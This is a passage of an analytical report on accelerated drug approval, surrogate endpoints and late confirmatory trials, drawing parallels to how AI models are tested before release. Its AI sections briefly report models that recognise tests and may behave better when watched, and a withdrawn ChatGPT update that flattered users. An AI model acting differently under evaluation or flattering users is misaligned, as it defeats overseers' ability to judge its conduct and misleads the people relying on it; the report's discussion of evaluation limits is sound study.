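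Each of the 102 uses had a confirmatory trial, and patients lived significantly longer in 34 of those trials. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. These figures cover only the successes, because the study's main analysis left out 30 uses that companies or FDA had withdrawn and 34 whose outcome was still pending. If none of the withdrawn uses prolonged life, counting them lowers the share with a proven gain in survival from a third to about a quarter.

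The drugs look better on a broader European scale that combines survival, quality of life and side effects, which Tibau and colleagues also used to grade the trials. Of the 98 confirmatory trials they could grade, 46 showed a high benefit, 29 an intermediate one and 23 a low one. Of the 101 early trials graded, 12 showed a high benefit and 62 a low one. Many of the drugs therefore turned out better than the first evidence suggested, although this may partly reflect the design of the early trials, which were small and mostly had no comparison group.

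In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ian Liu and colleagues at Harvard followed cancer drugs from the date of accelerated approval, so they counted failures too. They looked at the 46 uses that FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017, early enough for more than five years of follow-up. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Show Benefit* reports that 20 of them (43 per cent) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven still had unfinished trials after a median of 6.3 years.

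A third count, in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, covers 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. There was evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33.

Some of the remaining drugs may prolong life despite these figures. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. This is humane, but it makes the two groups' survival more alike. Other trials are too small to detect a modest gain. However, some drugs that delayed tumour growth shortened patients' lives, mostly when the delay was small or the drug was very toxic. Tumour growth is a surrogate that reflects only the drug's effect on the disease, so it misses deaths caused by the drug's other effects.

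Outside cancer, researchers have often not checked at all whether surrogates predict outcomes for patients. In 2018, FDA published a table of surrogates it may accept (Jordan, 2024, *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*). Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues took 37 of the table's entries for chronic diseases other than cancer and searched for meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients.

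Researchers found no meta-analyses for 22 of 37 surrogate markers used outside oncology (Craven, 2024, *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses*). For the other 15, published meta-analyses covered 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome. Fifty-nine of these pairings had an R² or a similar coefficient, and the evidence was strong for ten. Some markers predicted outcomes well, including a breathing test for chronic lung disease and the amount of protein in the urine for certain kidney diseases.

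Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* reports FDA's reply that it looks at far more than published meta-analyses, including its own internal analyses. It also reports the response from Joseph Ross of Yale, the study's senior researcher, that the agency should then publish those internal analyses. FDA's position is reasonable for accelerated approval but harder to defend for ordinary approval, which accounts for most of the markers Wallach's team studied. Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* notes that FDA officials used to describe evidence from meta-analyses as the usual minimum for ordinary approval.

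### Why full approval is not proof of longer life

The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 uses in Liu's group to full approval, although only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. So at least nine uses received full approval without evidence that the drug helped patients live longer or better.

FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions of cancer drugs from accelerated to regular approval between 2013 and 2023. FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on tumour shrinkage, sometimes combined with how long the shrinkage lasted. It converted the remaining one despite a negative trial.

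Delaying a tumour's growth may be worthwhile in itself if it spares a patient pain or another round of chemotherapy. Researchers can measure whether it does, but most of the trials in Tibau's study did not report quality of life.

In 30 of the 48 conversions, the final approval also covered different patients from the original, most often people at an earlier stage of treatment. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) quotes Edward Cliff, who led the study with Liu, as warning that if the trial in the new group fails, doctors still do not know whether the drug helps the people who have been taking it.

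Liu's later study of 50 products for other diseases had similar findings. *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025) reports that FDA had converted 19 of the 50 to full approval, ten based on surrogate endpoints, and that for seven the confirmatory trial had the same endpoint as the original trial. Liu argues that a company has little reason to run another trial after full approval, because the result might be bad, and that FDA can no longer require one.

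Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory, and a colleague found that companies were more likely to finish confirmatory trials on time and convert to full approval when FDA let them use easier endpoints. A high conversion rate can therefore partly reflect undemanding trials. Parikh still thinks most of these drugs are confirmed because they work, and he told Precision Medicine Online that early access had improved many of his patients' lives.

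### Exondys 51

Two drug approvals illustrate the argument over surrogates. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease, mostly of boys, whose muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. Exondys 51 (eteplirsen) makes cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can produce a shortened version of the protein. It could work in about 13 per cent of patients. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, naturally have a shortened dystrophin, so an increase in this shortened protein seemed a promising surrogate.

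The difficulty was that eteplirsen produced very little dystrophin. Luciana Borio, FDA's acting chief scientist, set out the evidence in a memo to the agency's head, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). The main study had 12 patients, four of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks. The drug's maker, Sarepta, reported large early increases in dystrophin, but FDA found its measurements unreliable. Three pathologists read the images again at FDA's request, without knowing which sample was which, and their results were much less favourable.

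After 180 weeks, the average increase in dystrophin was 0.93 per cent of the normal level. A different test seemed to show a much larger increase, with the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin rising from about 1 to 17 per cent, but it counted a fibre as positive however little dystrophin it contained. The FDA then asked for measurements from a second study and sent staff to the laboratory to watch. The increase in that study was about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of normal.

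People with Becker dystrophy typically have between 10 and 50 per cent of the normal level of dystrophin. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10 per cent would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The trials found no improvement in how far patients could walk in six minutes.

Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway. She set aside the disputed early measurements, relied on the later ones, and concluded that even this increase was reasonably likely to help. She had some scientific support. In a letter published by UCLA (2016), researchers argued that very small amounts of dystrophin affect the disease in people and animals, and that nobody had found a level too low to matter. They also thought the treated boys were declining more slowly than usual. Thirty-six scientists had signed an earlier letter making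 the case. In 2012, Congress had told FDA to consider new approaches to surrogates for rare diseases, where large trials may be impossible.

Ellis Unger, a senior official under Woodcock, appealed the decision. He agreed that the drug produced some dystrophin but thought the amount was far too small to predict a benefit. Borio's review board found that Woodcock had followed the proper process and urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or ask outside experts to do so. Califf declined to overrule Woodcock, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*, and FDA approved the drug in September 2016.

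RAPS reported that Unger had warned the decision might set a precedent for how small a change in a surrogate FDA would accept. FDA later gave accelerated approval to two related Sarepta drugs, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021, also because they increased dystrophin.

The follow-up has been poor. The study FDA required for Exondys 51 tests whether higher doses work better, but BioPharma Dive (2025) points out that it does not test whether the drug slows the disease at all. Sarepta still missed the study's deadline. In November 2025 it announced that the sister drugs had failed their confirmatory trial. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair-climbing speed between treated patients and those on placebo was not statistically significant. Sarepta blamed COVID-19, during which many participants missed doses, and said that the results looked better when those participants were excluded.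 Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), a patients' group, passed this explanation on to families. The explanation could be right, but a company that excludes patients after seeing the results can easily get a better result by chance.

That trial did not test Exondys 51. But all three drugs work in the same way, and FDA approved them on the same surrogate, so the failure is evidence against the original prediction. In 2026 FDA agreed to review applications for full approval of the other two. Sarepta still lists all three under accelerated approval, almost ten years after the dispute over Exondys 51.

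### Aduhelm

Biogen's Aduhelm removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. One of its two large trials found somewhat slower mental decline at the high dose, and the other found no benefit. The FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval.

In June 2021 FDA approved the drug through the accelerated pathway instead. It reasoned that the trials gave conflicting results on patients' memory and thinking but clearly showed that the drug removed amyloid, and that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Many scientists believe that amyloid helps cause Alzheimer's, and patients had few other options.

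Three of the advisers resigned. Critics asked how FDA could rely on a predicted clinical benefit when it already had direct evidence about that benefit and had found it inadequate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that two U.S. House committees investigated and raised the possibility that FDA had used the pathway to get around the inadequate evidence. The drug had serious safety concerns, and Biogen initially priced it at $56,000 a year. Medicare's administrators restricted coverage of the whole class of drugs because they were not convinced that clearing amyloid helped patients. Biogen has since withdrawn Aduhelm.

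Results from a related drug, Leqembi, strengthen the case for amyloid as a surrogate. Leqembi also removes amyloid, and FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023. The agency converted this to full approval later that year, after a trial in which the drug slowed mental decline by about 27 per cent, a modest but real effect. Even so, the three meta-analyses that Wallach's team found on amyloid had conflicting results. The critics' objection to Aduhelm holds even if amyloid is a good surrogate, because a surrogate is useful when the outcome is still unknown but is weak grounds for overriding a disappointing outcome already measured.

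### What stands in for a surrogate in AI

AI developers cannot observe the outcome that matters, serious harm to people, until a model is in use. Before then, they rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, attacks on the model's safeguards (red-teaming), and the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model refuses (its refusal rate).

If a model passes a test of a dangerous capability, that is fairly good evidence that it has the capability, because it has done the dangerous thing. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since a more skilful user might have succeeded. Refusal rates depend on which requests are tested, and people who want to cause harm will reword theirs until one works.

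Any test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, and testers try 10,000 conversations that perfectly resemble real use. They have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, it will fail about 1,000 times daily. Red-teamers can find such failures sooner by looking for them deliberately, but their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter them.

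Buyse and colleagues wrote only about medicine, but their reasons why surrogates can mislead have close counterparts in AI. A careful developer may have both a model with a high refusal rate and a good team monitoring misuse. A competitor can match that rate without such a team by training its model to refuse the same kinds of request, much as the new drug in the invented trial produced more shrinkage without more survivors. A new model may also refuse more requests than the last one but act more independently, which creates dangers that a refusal rate does not measure. Developers also respond to test results, as doctors do. If an alarming capability test leads a company to add strong safeguards, the model with the worst result might do the least harm.

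To find out how well these tests predict harm, researchers would need test results from many models, each paired with a measure of the harm the model went on to cause. This is the equivalent of what Buyse and colleagues ask for in medicine. Developers hold most of the data on misuse, and much of the harm is hard to count. The evidence so far is mostly individual cases, several of them discouraging. In two of these, the tests missed a kind of behaviour that nobody had looked for hard enough. OpenAI's staff expected people to use GPT-3 for disinformation, but people used it for a good deal of medical spam. In 2025 the company had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests but flattered users.

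Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI developers rely too heavily on testing finished models. They study safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases mostly treat a finished model as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also test their aircraft, but their confidence comes largely from the decisions they made throughout the design. The paper gives a good reason not to base a release on tests alone, although it does not measure how often AI tests fail, and aircraft engineers understand their designs far better than anyone understands a large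 AI model.

A further problem is that recent AI models, unlike tumours in a drug trial, sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A few have said so during the test, and others may have noticed without saying so. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Developers can make their tests more like real use, but a more capable model may also be better at noticing the remaining differences.

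Frequent releases could help show which tests to trust. Each new model lets its developer compare what the tests predicted with what users experienced, and there could be enough of these comparisons within a few years. But in the bowel cancer trials, a surrogate that worked almost perfectly under one set of treatments worked much less well under the next. Similarly, a test that predicted the behaviour of chatbots may not predict the behaviour of models that work for days without supervision.

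Even an imperfect test can change a decision. In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about its conduct. Early measures are meant to allow this kind of action before a model can harm the public. It is harder to say whether the tests were right, because nobody outside OpenAI has used the model and there is no record of its behaviour in use to compare with the prediction.

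## Are the postponed studies completed?

Companies eventually finish most confirmatory trials, but they finish about half of them late. Published figures seem to conflict more than they do, mainly because some researchers count only trials that are still open, while others combine confirmatory trials with every other kind of study that the FDA can order after approval.

### Confirmatory trials in the United States

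Almost all the early cases have been resolved. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, FDA granted 111 accelerated approvals in the pathway's first two decades. By the end of 2021, it had converted 88 of them to regular approval, and only five still had a confirmatory trial outstanding. It had also converted 51 of the 167 approvals from the third decade, but many of the rest were too recent for anyone to expect a result.

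After the dispute over Aduhelm, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, examined the unfinished trials and published the findings in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (HHS OIG, September 2022). Of 278 drug applications with accelerated approval, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those (34 per cent) were past an original completion date (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2022). Four companies were more than five years late, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*.

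The other two-thirds of trials will not necessarily finish on time. A quarter of all accelerated approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*, so many of the 104 open trials had not reached their deadlines. The inspector general's count also excludes trials that companies had already finished, including any that finished late.

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covered 177 trials, both finished and unfinished, that FDA had required for 140 drug uses approved between January 2012 and July 2021. It compared each trial with the deadline that FDA and the company had agreed on, typically 3.5 years after approval. In September 2021, 77 of the trials were unfinished but not yet due. Of the other 100, which were finished or due, 54 were late.

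| Situation in September 2021 | Trials | Median time past the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Company met the requirement, or withdrew the use, by the deadline | 46 | None |
| Company met the requirement late | 27 | 1.0 year |
| Company withdrew the use late | 3 | 1.4 years |
| Trial overdue and still unfinished | 24 | 1.8 years so far |

Of the trials that were due, 54 per cent were late, and this is the better measure of punctuality. Dividing the 54 late trials by all 177 would give 31 per cent, close to the inspector general's figure, but would count trials not yet due as on time. The 54 per cent figure may slightly understate lateness, because Deshmukh and colleagues counted a requirement as fulfilled if FDA had released the company from it.

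Of the 84 cancer trials, 39 were late, compared with 15 of the 16 trials for other diseases. But 14 of those 16 were for blood disorders, so we can infer little from this comparison about trials for conditions such as heart disease or dementia.

A more recent count covers only trials that are overdue and unfinished. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 such trials in FDA's database in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. Half were less than about five months late. Seven were more than a year late, and the most overdue was almost five years late.

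Dardouri and DiStefano also estimated how many Americans each delay might affect. The smallest group was about 334 people with advanced synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer of the soft tissues. The largest was between 33,700 and 36,500 people with a genetic type of lung cancer for which the FDA has approved the drug adagrasib. These estimates cover everyone eligible for treatment, many of whom will be taking something else, and the paper gives no total across the 24 trials. The number of patients taking a drug with an overdue trial therefore remains unknown.

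### Everything else FDA orders

Confirmatory trials are a small part of what the FDA requires after approval. Postmarketing requirements also include studies of suspected side effects and of how a drug works in children. Companies also agree to studies that the law does not require, called postmarketing commitments.

In September 2026 KFF Health News, a US health newsroom, published an analysis of FDA data on these wider obligations for drugs and medical devices. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that hundreds of studies were behind schedule, including a safety study of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, which had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients by autumn 2025.

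FDA describes much the same situation more positively. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 1,147 of the 1,636 open requirements (70 per cent) were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year. The other 489 were not, so it is correct to say both that most were on schedule and that hundreds were not.

New studies inflate the 70 per cent figure because they have had no time to fall behind. Of the 252 studies that FDA required during the 2024 fiscal year, 220 had not begun. Tracking a single year's requirements gives a fairer measure. FDA imposed 316 in the 2018 fiscal year, and about six years later companies had fulfilled 112 (35 per cent) and were behind on 75 (24 per cent). The rest had another status, such as being on schedule or waiting for FDA to review a final report.

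Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues found a much more favourable result in a study that Al-Faruque reported in July 2026. They looked at 370 drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023, and found 88 postmarketing trials for 59 of them. By the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 of these trials (86 per cent) and published the results of 67.

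This finding is consistent with the evidence of lateness, since a trial that finishes two years late still counts as complete. The selection also matters, because FDA has imposed an average of 299 requirements a year since 2018, and 88 trials from eight years of approvals are a small part of what companies must do. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that companies simply abandon their studies. Siebert and colleagues also found that companies published 94 per cent of completed efficacy trials but only 75 per cent of safety trials, which is less comforting for anyone hoping to learn about dangers after release.

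FDA can also close a requirement without getting the study. In 2007 Congress told the agency to work through its backlog of unfinished postmarketing studies, of which the drug centre had 1,553. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that the centre had closed 98 per cent of them by the end of 2024. Companies had fulfilled 1,119, FDA had released them from another 406, about a quarter of the total, and 28 were still open after more than 17 years. FDA may have good reasons to release a company, for instance if a study has become impossible or the question no longer matters. But readers could mistake the 98 per cent closure rate for the share of questions that companies had answered.

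### The European record

EMA's account of the first ten years of conditional approval is favourable. Companies had 87 specific obligations, and most needed no change to their content or due date. EMA extended the due dates of 11 by more than a year. Companies submitted data for 20 of 61 obligations more than a month early.

Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues at Utrecht University reached a less favourable result in *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019). They followed 69 obligations for 26 medicines, and companies submitted the data late for 55 per cent of the obligations.

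The two accounts mostly measure different things. EMA's 11 cases are only those with an extension of more than a year, and its total includes obligations that were not yet due. Bloem and colleagues compared the submission date with the original deadline, so they counted a study two months late as late. If EMA moved a deadline by six months and the company met the new one, EMA could count the deadline as met while Bloem and colleagues recorded a delay. An earlier study by the same group, *Risk factors associated with post-marketing changes in specific obligations* (Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2017), fits EMA's account well. It found a change of wording or planning in almost a third of obligations, so about two-thirds had none.

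European studies often seem to arrive late, but usually only by months. However, *Oncologic orphan drugs approved in the EU*, a study of drugs for rare cancers, cites earlier findings that half of the studies attached to conditional authorisations finish with a "substantial delay".

Yearly renewal in Europe has not obviously made studies there more punctual. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares cancer approvals in the two systems as they stood in December 2018. Half of the European approvals with clinical obligations had met all of them, but only one had met them all on time. The other half still had open obligations, all behind schedule. Of 17 US approvals, five had met their obligations on time and eight late, while four still had open obligations, two of them late.

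For drugs on the early pathways, the median delay was six months in Europe and zero in the United States. The US figure is partly due to five cases in which FDA released the company from its obligation and the researchers, following FDA, counted the obligation as fulfilled on time. With so few drugs, the difference is weak evidence that American companies are more punctual, but the figures show no sign that annual renewal makes European companies more punctual.

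More recent cancer drugs show that the wait can be long even when no study is late. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont et al., 2026) followed 26 medicines until March 2025. For nine of them, the last deadline was more than five years after authorisation. Fourteen were still conditional in March 2025, and according to the dates the paper lists, only four of those had passed their last deadline. Trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug, was three years past its date, and sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, was two. Even for these four, the studies may not have been late, since a company can submit data on time and then wait for EMA's review or receive a new obligation.

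EMA occasionally accepted weaker evidence than it had first requested. The maker of Diacomit, which treats a severe childhood epilepsy called Dravet syndrome, was supposed to run a randomised trial against placebo. The consortium running the trial broke up, approvals were slow, and new data suggested that the trial would probably not answer the question. EMA agreed to observational data instead. It made a similar concession for the HIV drug Intelence because a study was recruiting too slowly. EMA made such major changes to only three of the 87 obligations, but a count of completed obligations does not show them.

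### Why the studies run late

Selling a drug early makes it harder to recruit patients for trials, and those with the most to gain from the drug are often the least willing to risk getting a placebo or an older treatment. Recruitment is hardest for rare diseases, where a trial may need a large share of the country's patients. The EMA lists difficulty recruiting among the common reasons for changing an obligation.

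Some studies run late because patients do better than expected. A survival trial has to wait for a set number of deaths, so it overruns if patients live longer than the researchers expected. EMA found cases like this, and others in which fewer cancers spread than expected.

Medical practice also changes during a long trial. If a better treatment becomes available, doctors may refuse to put patients on the older one that the trial uses for comparison. Medical Economics reports that the inspector general named this as a common difficulty, along with changes in the drug's ownership.

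Companies have a financial reason to delay the trial, because they can sell the drug before finishing it. Suppose a drug would earn its maker $200 million a year after costs, and the maker believes there is a one-in-four chance that the trial will fail and end sales. If the company could not sell the drug until the trial was over, a year's delay would cost it $150 million on average, because there is a three-in-four chance that the trial would succeed and the company would have lost a year of sales before the patent expires. Under accelerated approval, a year's delay instead gains the company $50 million on average, because if the drug is going to fail, the company sells it for one more year.

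The calculation leaves out some reasons to hurry. Full approval reassures doctors and insurers, and a trial in patients at an earlier stage of disease can open a much larger market. These rewards matter most to a company that expects its drug to succeed, so one would expect the best drugs to reach full approval first, and they do. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* reports that in Tibau and colleagues' study of 102 cancer uses, full approval took a median of 2.15 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not.

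This doesn't prove that companies stall when they expect bad news. A large benefit is easier to detect, so a trial of a very good drug may end early for purely statistical reasons. Deshmukh and colleagues could not determine why their trials were late. The inference for a patient is the same whatever the cause, and Ariadna Tibau Martorell, who led the cancer study, told Healio that a late trial should be "a cautionary sign".

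The wait can be very long when a drug fails. Healio reports that Catherine Hwang of Oregon Health & Science University and colleagues studied four cancer uses that were later withdrawn, and found that 12 to 113 months passed between accelerated approval and the first public news of a negative trial. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, an HHS OIG review of 24 drugs, identified three that FDA had approved despite the concerns of its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two are off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. Three drugs are too few to establish a pattern, but prompt results were especially important for these approvals.

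Companies also face few consequences for missing a deadline, as Deshmukh and colleagues conclude. RAPS's *FDA disputes article* describes a search of FDA's warning letters since 2012 that found only one about postmarketing requirements, sent to Merck over a late study of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet.

The European Commission has a stronger penalty available in principle. Under a 2007 regulation, it can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its annual EU turnover for breaching the obligations attached to an authorisation. For a large company, that could be many times the cost of the missing study. But the threat is effective only if the Commission is willing to carry it out, and a company that misses a deadline commits no breach if the regulator has already agreed to a new one. EMA's ten-year review records no authorisation that the Commission revoked or suspended.

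Japan has gone further for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells. According to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*, a conditional approval there ends automatically if the company does not obtain standard approval within a set period. This restores much of the company's financial incentive to finish the study, but patients could lose access to a good drug if its trial is slow.

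### What the 2022 reform changed

Before the reform, some companies did not start the confirmatory trial until well after approval. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* analysed 30 years of federal data in 2022 and found that 50 of the outstanding confirmatory studies (42 per cent) had taken more than a year to begin or had not begun.

Congress responded by letting FDA require that a trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval. The requirement addresses both main causes of delay. Before approval, patients usually cannot get the drug from their own doctor, so a trial offers them a chance of receiving it. The company also cannot sell the drug, which gives it a strong reason to set up recruitment at hospitals and start enrolling patients.

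The best evidence for the rule comes from drugs approved before it existed. In Tibau and colleagues' study, drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval reached full approval in a median of 2.78 years, compared with 5.59 years for the others. But the study's main comparison included only drugs that eventually reached full approval, and companies that start trials early may differ in other ways, such as having more money or more confidence in the drug. Requiring a reluctant company to start early may therefore save less time than the 2.8-year gap suggests.

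Starting a study early also doesn't guarantee that its results will arrive on time. In Europe, 48 of the 77 studies that EMA imposed in the first ten years were already running when it imposed them, and companies still submitted much of their data late. In the United States, a company that has enrolled its first patients can still struggle to enroll the rest after the drug goes on sale.

The reform's other main tool is the progress report, due about every 180 days. Frequent reports should let FDA notice poor recruitment while there is still time to add hospitals or change the design, but only if companies send them. FDA's older system asks for an annual report on every postmarketing study. Eglovitch reports that of the 750 due in the 2024 fiscal year, 66 came late and 101 had not arrived by the end of the year, so companies missed the deadline for 22 per cent of them. These figures don't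 cover the new 180-day reports, but many of the same companies write both.

Delays show some signs of shortening. The 24 overdue trials that Deshmukh and colleagues found in September 2021 were a median of 1.8 years late, while the 24 that Dardouri and DiStefano found in January 2026 were a median of 4.6 months late. The two analyses used slightly different methods, and the earlier one included only approvals since 2012. Companies also withdrew 18 drug applications between January 2021 and the inspector general's 2022 report, which may have removed some of the longest delays from the later count. The drop is still large enough to suggest that FDA and companies have been resolving the longest delays.

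It is hard to say how much of this is due to the reform, because most of the trials that began under the new rules have not yet reached their deadlines. If FDA still sets deadlines about 3.5 years after approval, a typical drug approved in early 2023 had a trial due in mid-2026.

### What AI developers deliver after release

There is no comparable completion rate for AI developers, because nobody keeps a public list of the evidence they owe. Most of the US counts above depend on FDA's imperfect public records of postmarketing requirements.

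The nearest thing to a deadline in AI is the expectation that a developer will publish its safety report when it releases a model. Meeting it should be much easier than completing a confirmatory trial, because the report mostly describes tests the developer has already run, and the remaining work is writing and review.

Some developers have nevertheless been late. In 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. Google also took about three weeks to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said the first release was experimental, but the public could already use the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework. It published the framework in August, along with a report on Grok 4, which it had released in July.

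A three-week delay matters more for an AI model than it would for a drug, because models have much shorter lives. If a model is a company's newest for six months, three weeks is more than a tenth of that time. A drug might sell for 12 years before cheap copies arrive, so even a one-year delay in its trial would cover only about a twelfth of that period.

Unlike drug companies, AI developers do not need to recruit people for a trial, since they can collect evidence about how people use a model from the day it is released. They therefore mostly cannot blame slow recruitment, which is probably the best excuse for a late drug study. But they have a similar financial incentive to delay. A developer already earns money from a released model, and a careful study of its harms could lead to restrictions or bad publicity. The staff who could do the study are also likely to be busy with the next model.

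A report published on time can still be misleading. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated. In a separate assessment that month, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

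METR, an outside reviewer, thus corrected the public record within about three months, far sooner than most confirmatory trials produce a result. It could do this because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, reasoning that it could also help other developers accelerate, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's conclusion.

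## Can a product be withdrawn once people use it?

Most companies give up an accelerated approval without contesting it once the confirmatory trial has failed. By February 2024, FDA had ended only three against the maker's wishes (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). FDA took between 7 and 30 months to move from proposing each of these withdrawals to a final decision, and two of the three drugs stayed on sale throughout.

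### How withdrawal works in the United States

Withdrawal usually starts in private, when FDA tells the company that the evidence no longer supports the approval. The company then asks the agency to withdraw it. Gilead did this in 2024 for one use of its cancer drug Trodelvy, after a trial in urothelial cancer (which affects the bladder and urinary tract) failed to show longer survival. A company has little to gain from a public dispute if it sells the same drug for other cancers and will want FDA to approve it for more.

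A company that refuses to withdraw a drug can take the matter to the FDA Commissioner. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the procedure for cases that began before the end of 2022. FDA's drug centre sent the company a notice with its reasons. The company had 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its data. A presiding officer then held a public hearing where the two sides questioned each other and a committee of outside experts voted, after which the Commissioner made the decision.

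The 2022 reform replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting. FDA must still give notice, explain its reasons and invite public comments. The company can appeal to the Commissioner or to a stand-in who took no part in the proposal and does not work under anyone who did. FDA has to convene outside experts only if the company asks for them and they have not already considered the case. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the law set no deadlines for any of these steps, so the speed of a withdrawal still depends largely on FDA.

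Under both procedures, the law allows but does not require FDA to withdraw an approval after a failed trial, so the agency can leave the drug on sale.

| | Avastin (breast cancer) | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | December 2010 | October 2020 | July 2023 |
| Approval ends | November 2011 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
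| Time from proposal to removal | 11 months | 30 months | 7 months |
| How the company contested it | Public hearing | Public hearing | Written appeal and a meeting |
| On sale during the dispute | Yes | Yes | No |

FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the disease's progression, although patients had not lived longer. Later trials did not confirm the benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival gain partly to deaths from the treatment. RAPS's *Accelerated approval in oncology* recounts that the drug's maker, Genentech, appealed against losing the approval, and that Commissioner Margaret Hamburg then withdrew it. The appeal took a year, but people whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed still often named Avastin as a case in which the accelerated approval pathway worked as intended. The drug stayed on the market for other cancers,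 so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. Its first trial enrolled 463 women. According to the medical review *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, 36.3 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent on placebo. The FDA thought it reasonably likely that fewer early births would mean healthier babies. It approved the drug on that basis and required a second trial to test whether babies were in fact healthier.

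The second trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and Medthority (2019) reported the result that March. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0 per cent of pregnancies on Makena and 11.5 per cent on placebo. A combined measure of deaths and serious complications in newborns was 5.4 per cent on Makena and 5.2 per cent on placebo. The trial also did not show the reduction in births before 37 weeks that had won Makena its approval. In FDA's analysis, 23 per cent of women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 22 per cent of those on placebo.

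Because Makena was already on sale and American doctors gave it as standard care, the second trial recruited poorly in the United States. Americans made up 22 per cent of the participants, while 61 per cent came from Russia and Ukraine. Covis Pharma, which bought Makena's previous owner after the FDA had proposed withdrawal, based its defence on this difference. It argued that the women in the second trial were at lower risk than those in the first, so their results did not cancel the earlier ones.

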